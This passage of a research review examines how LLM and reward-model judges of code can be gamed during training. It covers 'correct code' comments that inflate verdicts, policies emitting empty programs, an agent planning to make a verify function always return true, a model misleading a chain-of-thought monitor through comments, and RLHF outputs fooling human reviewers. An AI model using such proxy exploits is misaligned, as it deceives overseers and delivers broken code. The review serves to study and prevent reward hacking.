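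Moon and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by asking Gemini to write at least three test cases before judging each Python program. The judge only reasoned through the tests; running them would have been a stronger check. The "correct code" comment still raised acceptance of correct programs by 8.1 points (8.4 under the original prompt) and of incorrect programs by 6.7 points (11.7 under the original prompt). The new prompt reduced the effect of misleading comments much more, but the judge's accuracy on unedited programs fell from 71.6% to 66.8%.

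### What a shift would mean in training

A single comment can raise a judge's acceptance rate without improving the code. When Moon and colleagues added the comment "correct code" to Python programs, the share that Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted rose from 64.2% to 82.8% for correct programs and from 19.3% to 34.7% for incorrect ones.

Suppose a policy writes correct programs a fraction p of the time, and the judge treats them as it treated the programs in the study. Its expected acceptance rate is then:

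- **Without the comment:** 0.642p + 0.193(1 − p)
- **With the comment:** 0.828p + 0.347(1 − p)

If a policy that is right half the time starts adding the comment to everything it writes, the judge's acceptance rate rises from 41.8% to 58.8%, even though no program has improved. To reach 58.8% without the comment, the policy would have to satisfy 0.193 + 0.449p = 0.588, which gives p ≈ 0.88. Adding the comment therefore raises the judge's score as much as going from solving half the tasks to solving 88% of them.

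Overall accuracy does not reveal that the comment makes the judge more likely to accept programs. On an equal mix of correct and incorrect programs, the judge was right 72.5% of the time without the comment and 74.1% with it. Accuracy rose because this judge had been rejecting too many correct programs, so accepting more programs fixed more verdicts than it made wrong.

In the same figures, adding the comment to a wrong program raises its chance of acceptance by 15.4 points, while replacing the program with a correct one raises it by 44.9. The comment therefore has about a third of the effect of a real fix, and it is far easier to write. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, it had 78% of the effect. The 8-billion-parameter version accepted 28.2% of wrong programs with the comment and only 12.0% of correct programs without it, so a policy trained on its verdicts could get more reward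 from adding the comment than from getting the task right.

### Later edit tests

*Aletheia* (2026), a study of models that verify code, uses a wider set of edits. Besides claims of correctness and expertise, the set includes claims that most developers prefer the program or that the judge itself wrote it, and minification, which compresses the code. *Aletheia* applies edits expected to raise the judge's rating to incorrect programs and edits expected to lower it to correct ones, so the expected biases push the judge towards the wrong answer.

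They measured the effect as the share of changed verdicts that changed to the wrong answer after an edit. A value of 0.5 means that the edit moved as many verdicts to the right answer as to the wrong one. Claims of correctness scored between 0.64 and 0.77, comments alleging an error in correct code between 0.53 and 0.82, and plain statements that correct code was incorrect between 0.60 and 0.86. The claim that the judge had written the code stayed close to 0.5. These results confirm the direction of the effect that Moon and colleagues found, but not its size, because a high share can come from a handful of changed verdicts.

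*CodeJudgeBench* (2025) tests judges on code generation, code repair and writing unit tests. It swaps the order of two candidates, and it also compares judging from the full response, the code with its comments, and the code alone. Removing text complements tests that add it. If the judge assesses correctness about as accurately from the code alone, the developer can remove comments before judging so that their claims earn no reward.

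### Where judges and developers disagree

An edit test covers only features that somebody has thought of. To find others, *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) starts from choices that developers made between two responses while using coding assistants. The study collected about 500 pairs each of completions inside an editor, edits to selected code, and answers in a chat. Thirteen judges then predicted which response the developer had chosen. They included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, several specialised judges and two reward models.

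Even the best judges did so only 6 to 18 points better than chance. The highest accuracies were 68.1% on completions, by Claude Sonnet 4, 67.4% in chat, and 56.1% on edits. These figures exclude pairs where the judge changed its choice when the two responses swapped places. With those pairs included, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy on completions was only 55.6%.

Other human annotators did not always agree with the developer's choice either. On a sample of 30 examples, their majority view matched it 83.3% of the time for completions, 66.7% for edits and 70.0% in chat. The sample is small, but it suggests that some of the judges' apparent errors, especially on edits, are differences of taste that no judge could predict.

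To explain the disagreements, the researchers drew up criteria with help from a language model and three engineers. GPT-5.1 marked which response in each pair better met each criterion. The researchers then fitted one logistic regression to the developers' choices and one to each judge's, and compared the weights. The weights differed significantly on eight criteria. On completions, judges gave too much weight to whether the code fit the required logic and too little to whether it was explicit and clear. They also undervalued clarity in edits. In chat, they overvalued explanation of the code and undervalued detail specific to the developer's problem. They also preferred longer explanations, while developers preferred shorter ones.

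Long explanations are therefore a plausible proxy feature for a policy trained to write chat answers. But the regressions show only that the features and the choices are correlated, and a language model did the marking. An edit test that lengthens the explanation without changing the code can check directly whether the judge rewards length.

Published leaderboards are a poor substitute for either test. Mittal and colleagues found that results on established judge benchmarks carried over only weakly to their three settings. Skywork Critic, a specialised judge, scored 93.3% on the general benchmark RewardBench but ranked in the middle on completions and edits.

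### Reward models beyond correctness

A reward model can be good at judging correctness but poor at judging the other qualities a developer wants to reward. Paul and colleagues tested this with about 8,900 pairs of programs in eight languages, each pair differing mainly on one of five criteria. Many of the pairs came from changes developers made to public code. The reward model had to score the better version higher, and guessing would be right half the time.

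The last column below gives accuracy on a separate set of Python pairs, the edited ones from *Aletheia*. All figures are percentages.

| Reward model | Correctness | Speed | Memory | Readability | Security | Edited pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 87.7 | 67.1 | 77.2 | 75.5 | 78.3 | 54.5 |
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 88.8 | 61.3 | 66.4 | 65.8 | 73.3 | 55.9 |
| AceCodeRM-32B | 73.7 | 57.9 | 40.5 | 46.4 | 49.6 | 64.8 |
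| CodeScaler-8B | 87.4 | 61.3 | 72.3 | 73.5 | 73.3 | 75.4 |
| Themis-RM-0.6B | 77.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 53.1 |
| Themis-RM-8B | 91.8 | 83.7 | 92.0 | 86.1 | 93.3 | 74.5 |
| Themis-RM-32B | 94.3 | 85.0 | 95.2 | 87.6 | 94.6 | 83.0 |

The first two are general-purpose reward models and the next two specialise in code. Paul and colleagues trained the Themis models themselves, on more than 350,000 pairs covering all five criteria. They call existing reward models largely unusable for criteria other than correctness. That description fits AceCodeRM-32B, which did no better than guessing on readability and security, but it seems too harsh for Athene-RM-70B, which was right about three times in four on both.

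Training on correctness alone did not close the gap. A version of Themis-RM-8B trained only on correctness pairs scored 90.3% on correctness but 62.3% on readability and 58.8% on speed. The Themis models also had an advantage on this benchmark because much of their training data came from the same kind of source and was selected in largely the same way, although the repositories and dates did not overlap.

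The models rank differently on the edited pairs. CodeScaler-8B and the two general-purpose models were almost equally accurate on ordinary correctness pairs, but on the edited pairs CodeScaler-8B was right 75.4% of the time and the other two were close to chance. Themis-RM-0.6B did well for its size on every ordinary criterion, but was also near chance when the edits favoured the wrong program. Part of the gap between ordinary and edited accuracy may come from the programs themselves, because the comparison has no scores for the same pairs before editing. A developer can check this by scoring each pair before and after editing.

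Larger models did better within the Themis family, where accuracy on edited pairs rose from 53.1% for the smallest model to 83.0% for the largest. Moon and colleagues found no benefit from size, but they compared general chat models that accepted very different shares of programs to begin with, whereas the Themis models shared their training data and method.

### Rewriting the rubric

Telling an LLM judge about a bias that a test has exposed may not remove it. The prompts in Mittal and colleagues' study told the judges to avoid position bias and ignore length, but many verdicts still changed with the order of the responses, and judges still favoured longer explanations in chat. The study did not test prompts without these instructions, so they may have reduced the biases somewhat.

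*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports a longer attempt at this kind of repair. Wahi, an AI research engineer, ran systems in which one language model rewrote prompts to raise a score that often came from another model. Most of the work concerned contracts and legal compliance, but in one part an LLM judge rated the quality of 54 code directories from 1 to 5.

That judge tended to reward code that looked professional. It gave 4 out of 5 for robustness to a backend service that never released memory in a busy loop, and praised its conventional names. A human expert gave the service 1. The judge also gave 4 to a library that contained production passwords and silently discarded every error, and described the error handling as defensive. A policy could score well with such a judge by wrapping its code in `try: ... except Exception: pass`, which hides faults instead of handling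 them. This edit can change behaviour, so it belongs among the test edits that should lower the score.

In an early prototype, an optimiser rewrote the judge's prompt to bring its ratings closer to the reference scores, and replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned prose without ratings, and the software that read its output filled in a default score of 3 for everything. Because a constant 3 was closer to the average human score than the judge's earlier mix of 4s and 5s, the mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, and the system selected the empty rubric as its best version. Only a human audit caught the mistake. Agreement with reference scores can therefore improve even when the judge loses all ability to tell good code from bad. A few deliberately broken programs would have exposed the fault here too.

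Wahi later spent six rounds calibrating the code-quality judge. The counts below follow from the percentages in the report.

| Round | Change | Exact matches out of 54 | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Tighter definitions to reduce leniency | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score caps for memory leaks in backend code | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 | 0.65 |
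| 5 | Score caps for unclosed subscriptions in frontend code | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Explanation before the score | 28 | 0.57 |

Rounds 2 to 5 revised the rubric's instructions to the judge, but agreement barely changed. Round 6 kept the rubric's wording and only required the judge to write its explanation before its score. Wahi interprets these results to mean that a judge that gives its score first then writes an explanation to justify it, and that restricting the output's form works better than adding advice.

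The evidence for this is thin. The best round matched only three more directories than the original rubric did, in single runs with models from one family. The reference scores are also weak, because senior engineers scored only 15 of the directories and a model tuned to agree with them labelled the other 39. The table therefore mostly measures how well one model agrees with another. Wahi is the sole author and the systems are private, so nobody else can reproduce the numbers. Putting the explanation first also doesn't eliminate bias. Moon and colleagues' judges already reasoned before giving a verdict, and the "correct code" comment still changed their verdicts.

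Calibrating on a few examples can overfit the prompt to them. One prompt reached 80% exact agreement on the 15 directories Wahi used to tune it, but only 51.9% on all 54.

A more detailed rubric can also give the policy more to imitate. In the compliance work, a judge compared an agent's explanations with those of human reviewers and gave heavy weight to certain standard terms. The optimiser made the agent open every explanation with a stock passage full of these terms. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding defects. Because the optimiser edited a prompt and changed no weights, the result shows that this kind of search can find the terms a judge rewards, but not how quickly reinforcement learning on code would find them. A code rubric that rewards "robust error handling" or "clear documentation" gives the policy similar phrases to imitate.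 After each revision, the developer therefore has to repeat the edit test on programs not used in the revision, and include edits that use the rubric's own vocabulary.

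## What happened when models were trained on judges that read code

Wahi's optimiser found the terms that a judge rewarded, but by rewriting a prompt. Testing whether reinforcement learning exploits a code judge in the same way requires training runs in which the judge supplies the reward and the resulting code is run against tests. Such runs are uncommon. Most work on reward models for code evaluates them only on judge benchmarks or in best-of-n selection, as Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *CodeScaler*. They trained the same models with rewards from tests and from three different judges, so the results can be compared directly.

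### One set of problems, four rewards

The main runs used DeepCoder, a set of about 24,000 programming problems, each with tests that an official solution has passed. Each run lasted 250 steps of GRPO, with eight programs per problem. One run gave a reward of 1 for passing all the tests and 0 otherwise. The others took their reward from SkyworkRM, a general-purpose reward model; AceCodeRM, a reward model for code; or CodeScaler, which the researchers built themselves.

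They then ran the trained models' programs on four benchmarks, ranging from basic exercises (MBPP) to contest problems (LiveCodeBench, CodeContests and CodeForces). The table shows the average percentage of programs that passed, with eight attempts per problem.

| Source of the reward | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-14B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.96 | 31.79 |
| Tests | 37.01 | 39.12 |
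| SkyworkRM | 29.33 | 35.08 |
| AceCodeRM | 33.19 | 38.17 |
| CodeScaler | 38.56 | 43.35 |

Training with any of the three judges improved the starting models, but only CodeScaler did better overall than training with tests. The other two judges did worst on hard problems. With the 14-billion-parameter model, training with AceCodeRM reached 81.2% on MBPP, compared with 75.5% for tests, but only 13.4% on CodeForces, compared with 20.8% for tests.

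These results don't show that the policies exploited SkyworkRM or AceCodeRM, because a judge that often ranks programs wrongly also produces a smaller gain, even if no proxy feature spreads. CodeScaler's 1.55-point lead over the tests on the smaller model is small, and the paper gives only one figure per run, with no range across repeated runs. Its 4.23-point lead on the larger model is more convincing. An earlier comparison in the paper puts the tests, AceCodeRM and SkyworkRM in the same order but gives quite different averages (14.41, 12.5 and 10.78), and the paper doesn't explain why.

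### A judge built from a policy's own attempts

CodeScaler is SkyworkRM with further training. To collect the data, Zhu and colleagues first trained Qwen3-8B-Base on the DeepCoder tests and kept the programs it wrote during training, except those from the first 100 steps. They then paired programs that passed every test with programs that failed at least one, which gave 52,574 pairs. They also added pairs in which the losing program solved a different problem, so that a policy couldn't get a high score with good code that ignored the task. Adding these pairs lowered the judge's average score for programs that solved a different problem from −6.87 to −14.85.

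The judge therefore learned from programs much like those it would later score. This should help if Gao and colleagues are right that quality declines mainly when outputs move outside the range the judge learned from. It also gave CodeScaler an advantage in the main comparison, because the judge had already been trained on tested solutions to the same problems. But on two other problem sets, the synthetic KodCode and rStarCoder, training with CodeScaler still beat training with the sets' own tests by 0.6 to 2.2 points on average.

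CodeScaler runs no tests when it scores a program, but everything it added to SkyworkRM came from test results. So the comparison is between raw test results and a model trained to predict them. DeepSeek's developers reported the same pattern in 2024, when a reward model trained on test results outperformed the raw results.

Zhu and colleagues attribute their gains to the reward model's finer signal. Under GRPO, a group in which every program fails its tests gives the policy no training signal, because all the rewards are equal. A reward model still ranks the failures, so a nearly correct program can earn a positive advantage. The drawback is that the judge also ranks programs when all of them are correct, as in the earlier docstring example.

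The tests can also give the wrong verdict. In one rStarCoder problem, the input could be as large as 30, but the generated tests stopped at 9. A program that tried every possible arrangement passed them all, although its running time grows exponentially and would exceed the limit on larger inputs. A judge trained on better tests may mark such a program as too slow.

The quality of the original tests still matters, because the judge learns their mistakes. The researchers built a second judge from attempts at KodCode problems, whose tests were written by a language model. A policy trained on rStarCoder with this judge scored 11.58 on CodeForces, worse than the 13.19 from training with rStarCoder's own tests and the 15.95 from training with the judge built from DeepCoder attempts.

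The researchers also tried counting a program as a winner if it passed more than 70% of its tests. The average fell slightly, from 38.56 to 37.94, and they concluded that the looser rule adds noise. The evidence for this is mixed, since scores rose on CodeContests and CodeForces but fell on MBPP and LiveCodeBench.

### The syntax gate

A test harness rejects broken code automatically, because the code doesn't run. A reward model only reads the code, so it may give a high score to something that looks plausible but contains a syntax error. Zhu and colleagues therefore put two checks in front of the judge. The answer has to contain a single complete code block, and a parser has to be able to build a syntax tree from it. An answer that fails either check gets a reward of 0. If it passes, the judge's raw score z becomes

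reward = ln(1 + exp(z))

Raw scores can be negative, so if invalid code got 0 and valid code kept its raw score, a working program with a score of −3 would rank below a program that doesn't parse. The formula turns −3 into about 0.05 and 0 into about 0.69, and leaves 10 almost unchanged, so every valid program ranks above every invalid one.

On logged programs from a DeepCoder run, CodeScaler gave correct programs an average raw score of 10.94 and incorrect ones 3.77. Suppose a group of four contains one correct program, two incorrect ones and one that doesn't parse, and the first three receive those average scores. Their GRPO advantages are about +1.59, −0.21, −0.21 and −1.17. Rewards from tests would give +1.73 to the correct program and −0.58 to each of the others. The gated judge therefore penalizes the unparseable program much more than the two incorrect ones.

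The share of invalid programs peaked at 30% to 37% during training, then fell to about 7% for the smaller model and 1.3% for the larger. To see how much the gate contributed, the researchers added it to SkyworkRM, the judge they had started from, and trained the 8-billion-parameter model again.

| Benchmark | SkyworkRM | SkyworkRM with gate | CodeScaler with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 18.50 | 20.74 | 24.80 |
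| CodeContests | 23.22 | 27.45 | 33.94 |
| MBPP | 67.59 | 69.79 | 75.90 |
| CodeForces | 8.00 | 10.00 | 19.61 |
| Average | 29.33 | 32.00 | 38.56 |

The gate and the reward formula together account for 2.7 points of the 9.2-point gap between SkyworkRM and CodeScaler, and the better judge accounts for the rest. The experiment did not include CodeScaler without the gate or AceCodeRM with it, so some of CodeScaler's lead over AceCodeRM may also come from the gate.

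The gate can't block most of the proxy features in the edit tests. A program still parses with `# correct code` at the top or with ten unused functions. The judge scores only the extracted program, so a confident explanation outside the code block can't raise the score, but comments inside the program can still affect it.

The same experiments show that a judge can score higher on benchmarks and still be worse to train on. SkyworkRM beat the smallest CodeScaler, which has 1.7 billion parameters, both at choosing the best of eight programs (41.2 against 38.2) and on RM-Bench, a general benchmark for reward models (81.5 against 78.8). Yet training on the small CodeScaler gave an average of 35.4, compared with 29.3 for SkyworkRM and 32.0 for SkyworkRM with the gate.

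### Errors that remained in CodeScaler

On the logged programs, CodeScaler scored the correct program higher in 87.9% of pairs, and the top-scoring program in a group was correct 79.8% of the time. Both figures probably overstate the judge's accuracy, since its training data came from the same model's attempts at the same problems.

Zhu and colleagues then examined 347 groups in which the judge scored a wrong program highest and 166 in which it scored a correct program lowest. The wrong programs that scored highest were 28% longer than the correct programs that scored highest in other groups, and contained 37% more algorithmic keywords. The correct programs that scored lowest were about half as long as the wrong programs that scored lowest in other groups. The researchers concluded that the judge relies partly on length and undervalues concise code.

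This reading is plausible, but the comparison is between programs for different problems. Harder problems tend to need longer programs and lead to more mistakes, so wrong programs could be longer even if the judge did not score longer programs higher.

Two answers to the same problem give clearer evidence. The task was to find the fewest swaps of neighbouring balls that move all the black ones to the right. A correct program of 278 characters scored about 4.0, while a 661-character program that moved the black balls to the left by mistake scored 7.5. The wrong program also had a comment on almost every step and the correct one had none, so the judge may have responded to the comments instead of the length. A developer could test this by removing the comments and scoring the program again.

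This kind of bias could spread during training, so the researchers extended one run from 250 to 650 steps and evaluated the model every 50 steps. The judge's score and pass@1 both rose steadily, which is good evidence that the run had not reached overoptimisation, at least for an 8-billion-parameter model on these problems.

Zhu and colleagues also say that the result confirms the absence of reward hacking, but the two curves can't show that. In the earlier notation, J = Q + B, and J, Q and B can all rise together. Part of the increase in the judge's score could have come from longer or more heavily commented programs. DeepCoder has tests, so the researchers could have checked this by plotting the judge's average score separately for correct and incorrect programs. If the average for incorrect programs rose during the run, the policy might have been learning to make wrong answers look better,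 although some of them could also have become closer to correct.

### Two failures on a larger set

The clearest failures came when the researchers expanded the problem set. They had GPT-4o write 20,000 new problems, which had no tests, and added them to the DeepCoder problems for a total of about 44,000. Training Qwen3-8B-Base on this set with CodeScaler gave an average of 39.60. The paper presents this as a gain of 14.64 points without test cases, but training on the DeepCoder problems alone had already gained 13.60 points.

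The run that used SkyworkRM as the judge collapsed. Its answers became extremely long and the reward dropped rapidly, so Zhu and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from before the collapse, which scored 30.98. The collapse itself was instability rather than proxy exploitation, because the judge's score fell. Longer answers may have raised that score for a while, but the researchers report only the fall.

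Performance declined continuously in AceCodeRM's run but did not collapse. The reported average was 32.43, well above the starting model's 24.96, so performance presumably rose before it fell. If AceCodeRM's score kept rising during the decline, that would point to proxy exploitation, but the paper doesn't report the reward trend. The run doesn't establish proxy exploitation, because the judge may simply have been too noisy to guide the policy.

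### The earlier AceCoder runs

AceCodeRM comes from *AceCoder* (Zeng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which had already compared it with tests as a source of reward. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite existing coding questions and invent about 20 tests for each. A stronger model then wrote a program for each question, and they removed any test the program failed. The final set had about 87,000 questions and 1.38 million tests.

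The judge was trained on about 300,000 pairs of programs, drawn from 16 samples per question. The winner in each pair had to pass more than 80% of its tests, so it could still contain a bug. The loser had to pass at least one test but trail the winner by more than 40 percentage points. Programs that failed every test were excluded because many had failed only through a small syntax error or a missing package. The judge therefore learned nothing from these pairs about code that doesn't parse, which is the weakness that CodeScaler's gate addresses.

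Zeng and colleagues used Reinforce++ to train three models with each reward. Like GRPO, this algorithm doesn't need a separate network to estimate how good an answer will be. The table gives average scores across versions of four code benchmarks.

| Starting model | Before training | AceCodeRM reward | Test reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 49.6 | 51.5 | 50.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base | 44.4 | 49.1 | 52.3 |
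| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 55.2 | 55.3 | 55.9 |

Training on the judge gave slightly better results than training on tests for the general model and worse results for both code models. The gap was largest for the base model, whose average score doesn't show its losses on individual benchmarks. Training on the judge raised its score on HumanEval, a set of short functions, from 61.6 to 83.5. But it lowered the score on BigCodeBench's completion tasks, which require the use of software libraries, from 45.8 to 41.9, and the score on LiveCodeBench from 28.7 to 25.7. Training on tests instead gave 48.6 on the BigCodeBench tasks and 28.5 on LiveCodeBench.

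Both runs used the same questions, so the questions alone don't explain the losses. Zeng and colleagues attribute the worse results with the reward model to "potential reward hacking". This explanation is a guess, because they show no reward curve and name no feature that became more common in the model's programs. A judge that ranked many programs wrongly could have caused the same losses even if the model never exploited it.

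The same judge was more useful for selecting programs than for training. Using it to choose the best of 32 programs from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct raised the average score to 57.8, from 55.2 for the model's single most likely answer. Training on the judge raised the average only to 55.3. One likely reason is that selection applies the judge only once, while its errors can accumulate over a training run.

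The selection results also contain a small hint of overoptimisation. With programs from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, choosing the one with the highest judge score from 16, 32 and 64 samples gave MBPP scores of 76.5, 76.2 and 74.6. More samples raise the highest judge score on average, so here a higher judge score went with a lower pass rate. But the drop is small enough to be chance, and the average over all the benchmarks kept rising, from 47.7 to 49.3.

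The choice of judge mattered a great deal in all these runs, as it did in Han and colleagues' experiment with planners. But none of the papers shows a judge's score rising over the same training steps in which scores on held-out tests fell.

### The model that wrote empty programs

One result appears to be a much clearer case of exploitation. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies on improving the quality of generated code, describes a policy that was rewarded only for code quality and learned to produce empty code or comments.

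That experiment, from Yao, Wang and colleagues' *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (2025), scored code with program-analysis tools that apply fixed rules, not with a learned judge. For security, the detector checks whether unsafe user input can reach a sensitive operation, such as a database query. For maintainability, it runs MyPy, which looks for missing or inconsistent types in Python code. A program gets 1 if the detector finds no problem and 0 otherwise.

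An empty program gets the full reward because the detector finds nothing in it. Yao and colleagues saw policies learn to exploit this in early experiments on the PurpleLLaMA dataset. They mention it briefly to explain the design of their final reward and give no figures, so it is unclear how quickly the behaviour appeared or how many outputs it affected.

To address this, they averaged the detector's reward with the share of unit tests the program passed, and gave −1 to code that didn't run. This favored working code, but an empty program that ran without an error could still earn half the maximum reward, as much as a working program with one security flaw.

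Kadam cites similar cases with other automated rewards. PurpCode, which describes a model trained to write secure code, reports that a simple pass/fail reward taught models that writing no code is always secure. In another study, penalties from static analysis alone pushed small models towards shorter answers.

Learned judges may instead push models towards longer programs. Kadam notes that reward models for general text often favour length and that a judge's readability score could have the same bias, though the review found no code study that controls for this. CodeScaler's errors are consistent with a preference for longer programs. But a learned judge won't necessarily give an empty program a low score, so Zhu and colleagues set that reward to 0 themselves.

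### The missing experiment on readability

The judges in the CodeScaler and AceCoder runs were all supposed to reward correctness. There is very little evidence about training on judges of readability, which tests can't measure. Kadam found no well-documented study that trained a model with a code reward model's readability or maintainability scores as the reward and then measured those qualities independently.

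The review covers work up to October 2026, so the gap is current, but the search was not exhaustive. Kadam tried to obtain 1,777 reports and could not get 687 of them. A language model also did much of the screening and data extraction, and Kadam reviewed its decisions.

Preference training on an LLM judge's labels comes close to the missing experiment. In CodeUltraFeedback, as Kadam describes it, a GPT-3.5 judge labelled the training data and also scored the trained model. After training, CodeLlama-7B-Instruct scored 7.08 with that judge, almost level with GPT-3.5-Turbo's 7.18, and its pass@1 rose from 37.9 to 43.1. The effects were smaller when GPT-4-Turbo did the judging. The rise in pass@1 shows that the model's code became more correct, but it can't show how much of the judge's score reflects better code rather than GPT-3.5's biases.

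A second judge might not settle the question, because LLM judges of readability vary greatly in quality. Kadam cites a study in which an LLM judge's readability scores for Python code had almost no correlation with human ratings (0.02). In Kadam's experiments, the scores from a judge with a length correction had a correlation of 0.79 with Kadam's own ratings of 440 outputs. Anyone who runs the missing experiment would first have to test the second judge against human ratings.

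Those experiments also show why the check has to be independent of the reward. Some of the techniques used static analysis to guide fine-tuning or repeated revision. Compared with best-of-n selection, they greatly reduced the number of issues those same analysers reported, but did not improve code complexity, the judge's score or security test results. The guidance came from fixed rules, so the result only suggests what might happen with a learned judge.

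Several of the other training failures that Kadam cites concern tests. In one developer's large training run, for example, an agent planned to tamper with a test by making a `verify` function always return true. DeepSeek's account of its helpfulness reward model concerns a learned judge, but not one that graded code.

CATCH, another study in the review, used a monitor that reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, to catch cheating. The monitor became less effective as the model learned to mislead it with code comments. This suggests that training can teach a model to exploit the same weakness that Moon and colleagues exposed by adding comments by hand, although the monitor was checking for cheating rather than judging code quality.

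### Programs that became harder for people to check

An older experiment shows that models can fool human reviewers too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter code model on problems from APPS, a benchmark with an average of 34 tests per problem. For the programming task, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise, rather than a score from a learned judge.

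The researchers chose this reward to imitate human evaluators, who in a pilot study had usually checked a program by writing two or three simple tests. The reward's correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between evaluators (0.63). Actual correctness correlated at only 0.49 with those verdicts.

Ten computer science and electronic engineering students then judged programs that the model had written before and after training. They had ten minutes for each program, could run it and write their own tests, and earned more for correct verdicts. They did not know which version of the model had written the program. They accepted programs written after training 14.3 percentage points more often, although the share of correct programs barely changed. Their error rate was 31.3% on programs written before training and 45.7% on those written after. On problems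 that the model got wrong both times, they accepted the wrong answers written after training 18.3 points more often.

The trained model learned to write programs that handled simple inputs and failed on harder ones. It also made fewer of the common mistakes that people look for, and its code became less readable. The reward neither favoured nor penalised unreadable code.

In a parallel experiment, the model answered questions about long passages, and this time learned reward models supplied the reward. The result was similar. With a reward model trained on general human preferences, approval rose by 9.4 points and evaluators' error rate rose from 40.8% to 48.2%, but accuracy barely improved. The trained model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

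The models were small by current standards and the evaluators were students working under a time limit, so the effect may differ in size when professionals review newer models. The experiment still matters for anyone who uses people to check a judge-trained policy, because if reviewers rely on the same shortcuts as the reward, their approval can rise with it even when the programs are no better. Wen and colleagues could detect this only because each APPS problem had many more tests than the two used for the reward.

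## What happened when models were trained on judges that look at rendered pages

Tests could have checked most of the programs described so far, but they help much less with web pages, slides and browser games, where code can run without error and still produce overlapping text or an unplayable game. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *ReLook* that front-end code, which runs in the browser, has no traditional unit tests for how it looks and behaves.

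Developers run the code in an automated browser, pass the result to a vision-language model (VLM), which accepts images as well as text, and use the resulting score as the reward. Some judges score only screenshots, while others have an agent click buttons and press keys, and grade what happens after each action.

Even tests of whether a page works can depend on a model. WebGen-Bench, a benchmark of 101 website requests, has 647 test cases, each with an operation and an expected result, but a VLM carries out the operation and decides whether the result matches.

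A comment like `# correct code` can't affect a judge that receives only screenshots, because comments don't appear on the page. But screenshots show only a few moments of the page's behaviour, and an agent that tests the page tries only a few actions, so a policy loses no reward by neglecting the rest.

### Games that looked good but did not work

*CogEvol* (2026), a technical report from the company CogEvol and Tsinghua University, describes models that generate slides and interactive teaching pages, including games. The original reward for interactive pages used static renderings to score appearance, content and layout at different screen sizes. It did not measure whether a page responded to input.

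The problem showed up in a training run of a 4-billion-parameter model, in which games made up a third of the batch. Game scores fell by 12.1 points, although the other page types the developers had emphasised improved. The policy was writing games with attractive opening screens, which gave the judge a good screenshot. Their interaction was broken, so they wouldn't have worked for a student.

The developers then added a probe, an automated browser that operates the page's controls and records whether they respond. They also added a gate for pages that fail outright. The probe makes up a quarter of the reward's weight, so without the gate a page with dead controls could earn up to 0.75 out of 1. When the developers retrained from the same checkpoint on the same data, game scores rose by 5.8 points.

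They also trained a 27-billion-parameter model with each reward. The table gives its scores on 500 test pages under the new reward. The middle column is calculated from the published scores for each page type.

| Training | Games | Other pages | All pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on interactive pages | 54.6 | 61.3 | 60.5 |
| Original reward | 18.8 | 65.1 | 59.6 |
| Reward with probe and gate | 57.6 | 64.5 | 63.7 |

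Training on the original reward removed most of the model's ability to write playable games. Only 60 of the 500 pages were games, so the overall score fell by less than a point, and a developer who looked only at that average would have missed the problem.

The report calls this reward hacking, but the evidence is incomplete. Exploiting a proxy should raise the judge's score, yet the original judge's score for the 27-billion-parameter model's games also fell, by 9.7 points. Training on the original reward failed to keep the games playable, but these figures don't show that broken games received higher rewards.

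The new reward also scored the test pages, which gives the model trained on it an advantage. Manual tests of complete courses provide some independent evidence. The share of unusable pages in those tests fell from 25% (6 of 24) before the change to 10% (3 of 30) after it. The samples were small and the prompts differed slightly, so the report treats the result as directional. The final model had no outright failures under the probe on the 500 test pages, but some pages in the manual tests were still unusable, so passing the probe may not be enough to make a page usable.

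### Games that became simpler

A judge that operates the page can create a different problem. *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to write browser games. In its system, WebCatalyst, an agent takes up to eight actions on each page. A judge compares the screenshots before and after each action, and a final judge turns these assessments into a score from 0 to 100. GPT-5.6 Terra serves as the agent and both judges.

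The researchers found that a policy could improve its interaction score by simplifying a page's visual structure or leaving out features, because the agent then had fewer chances to find a fault. The judge received evidence of a few working interactions even though the user got a plainer, smaller game. The final judge received written assessments but no screenshots, and its formula gave aesthetics only 15% of the weight.

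To counter this, the researchers added a comparison with a reference page, which they call Visual Anchor:

1. Before training, GPT-5.5 writes a page for each request, and the agent operates it.
2. During training, the system selects the highest-scoring screenshot from the reference page and from the policy's page.
3. A VLM compares the two screenshots and rates how much worse the policy's page looks, from 0 to 100. A page that looks as good or better gets 0.
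4. The system subtracts this penalty from the judge's score and divides the result by 100.

Suppose a simplified game scores 80 and a richer one scores 70. If the simplified game loses 30 points to a penalty and the richer one loses none, their rewards are 0.5 and 0.7, so GRPO now favours the richer game.

The table shows the effect of each component. Website accuracy comes from WebGen-Bench, and the game scores come from Cookie-Bench, which has 156 requests for small games.

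| Training reward | Website accuracy | Game aesthetics | Game functionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 48.8 | 81.5 | 56.1 |
| Agent and judge only | 52.2 | 71.3 | 60.5 |
| With the starting model's pages as references | 55.5 | 82.7 | 57.3 |
| With GPT-5.5's pages as references | 56.8 | 82.3 | 58.2 |
| With GPT-5.5's pages and credit for code that ran | 56.9 | 87.5 | 63.2 |

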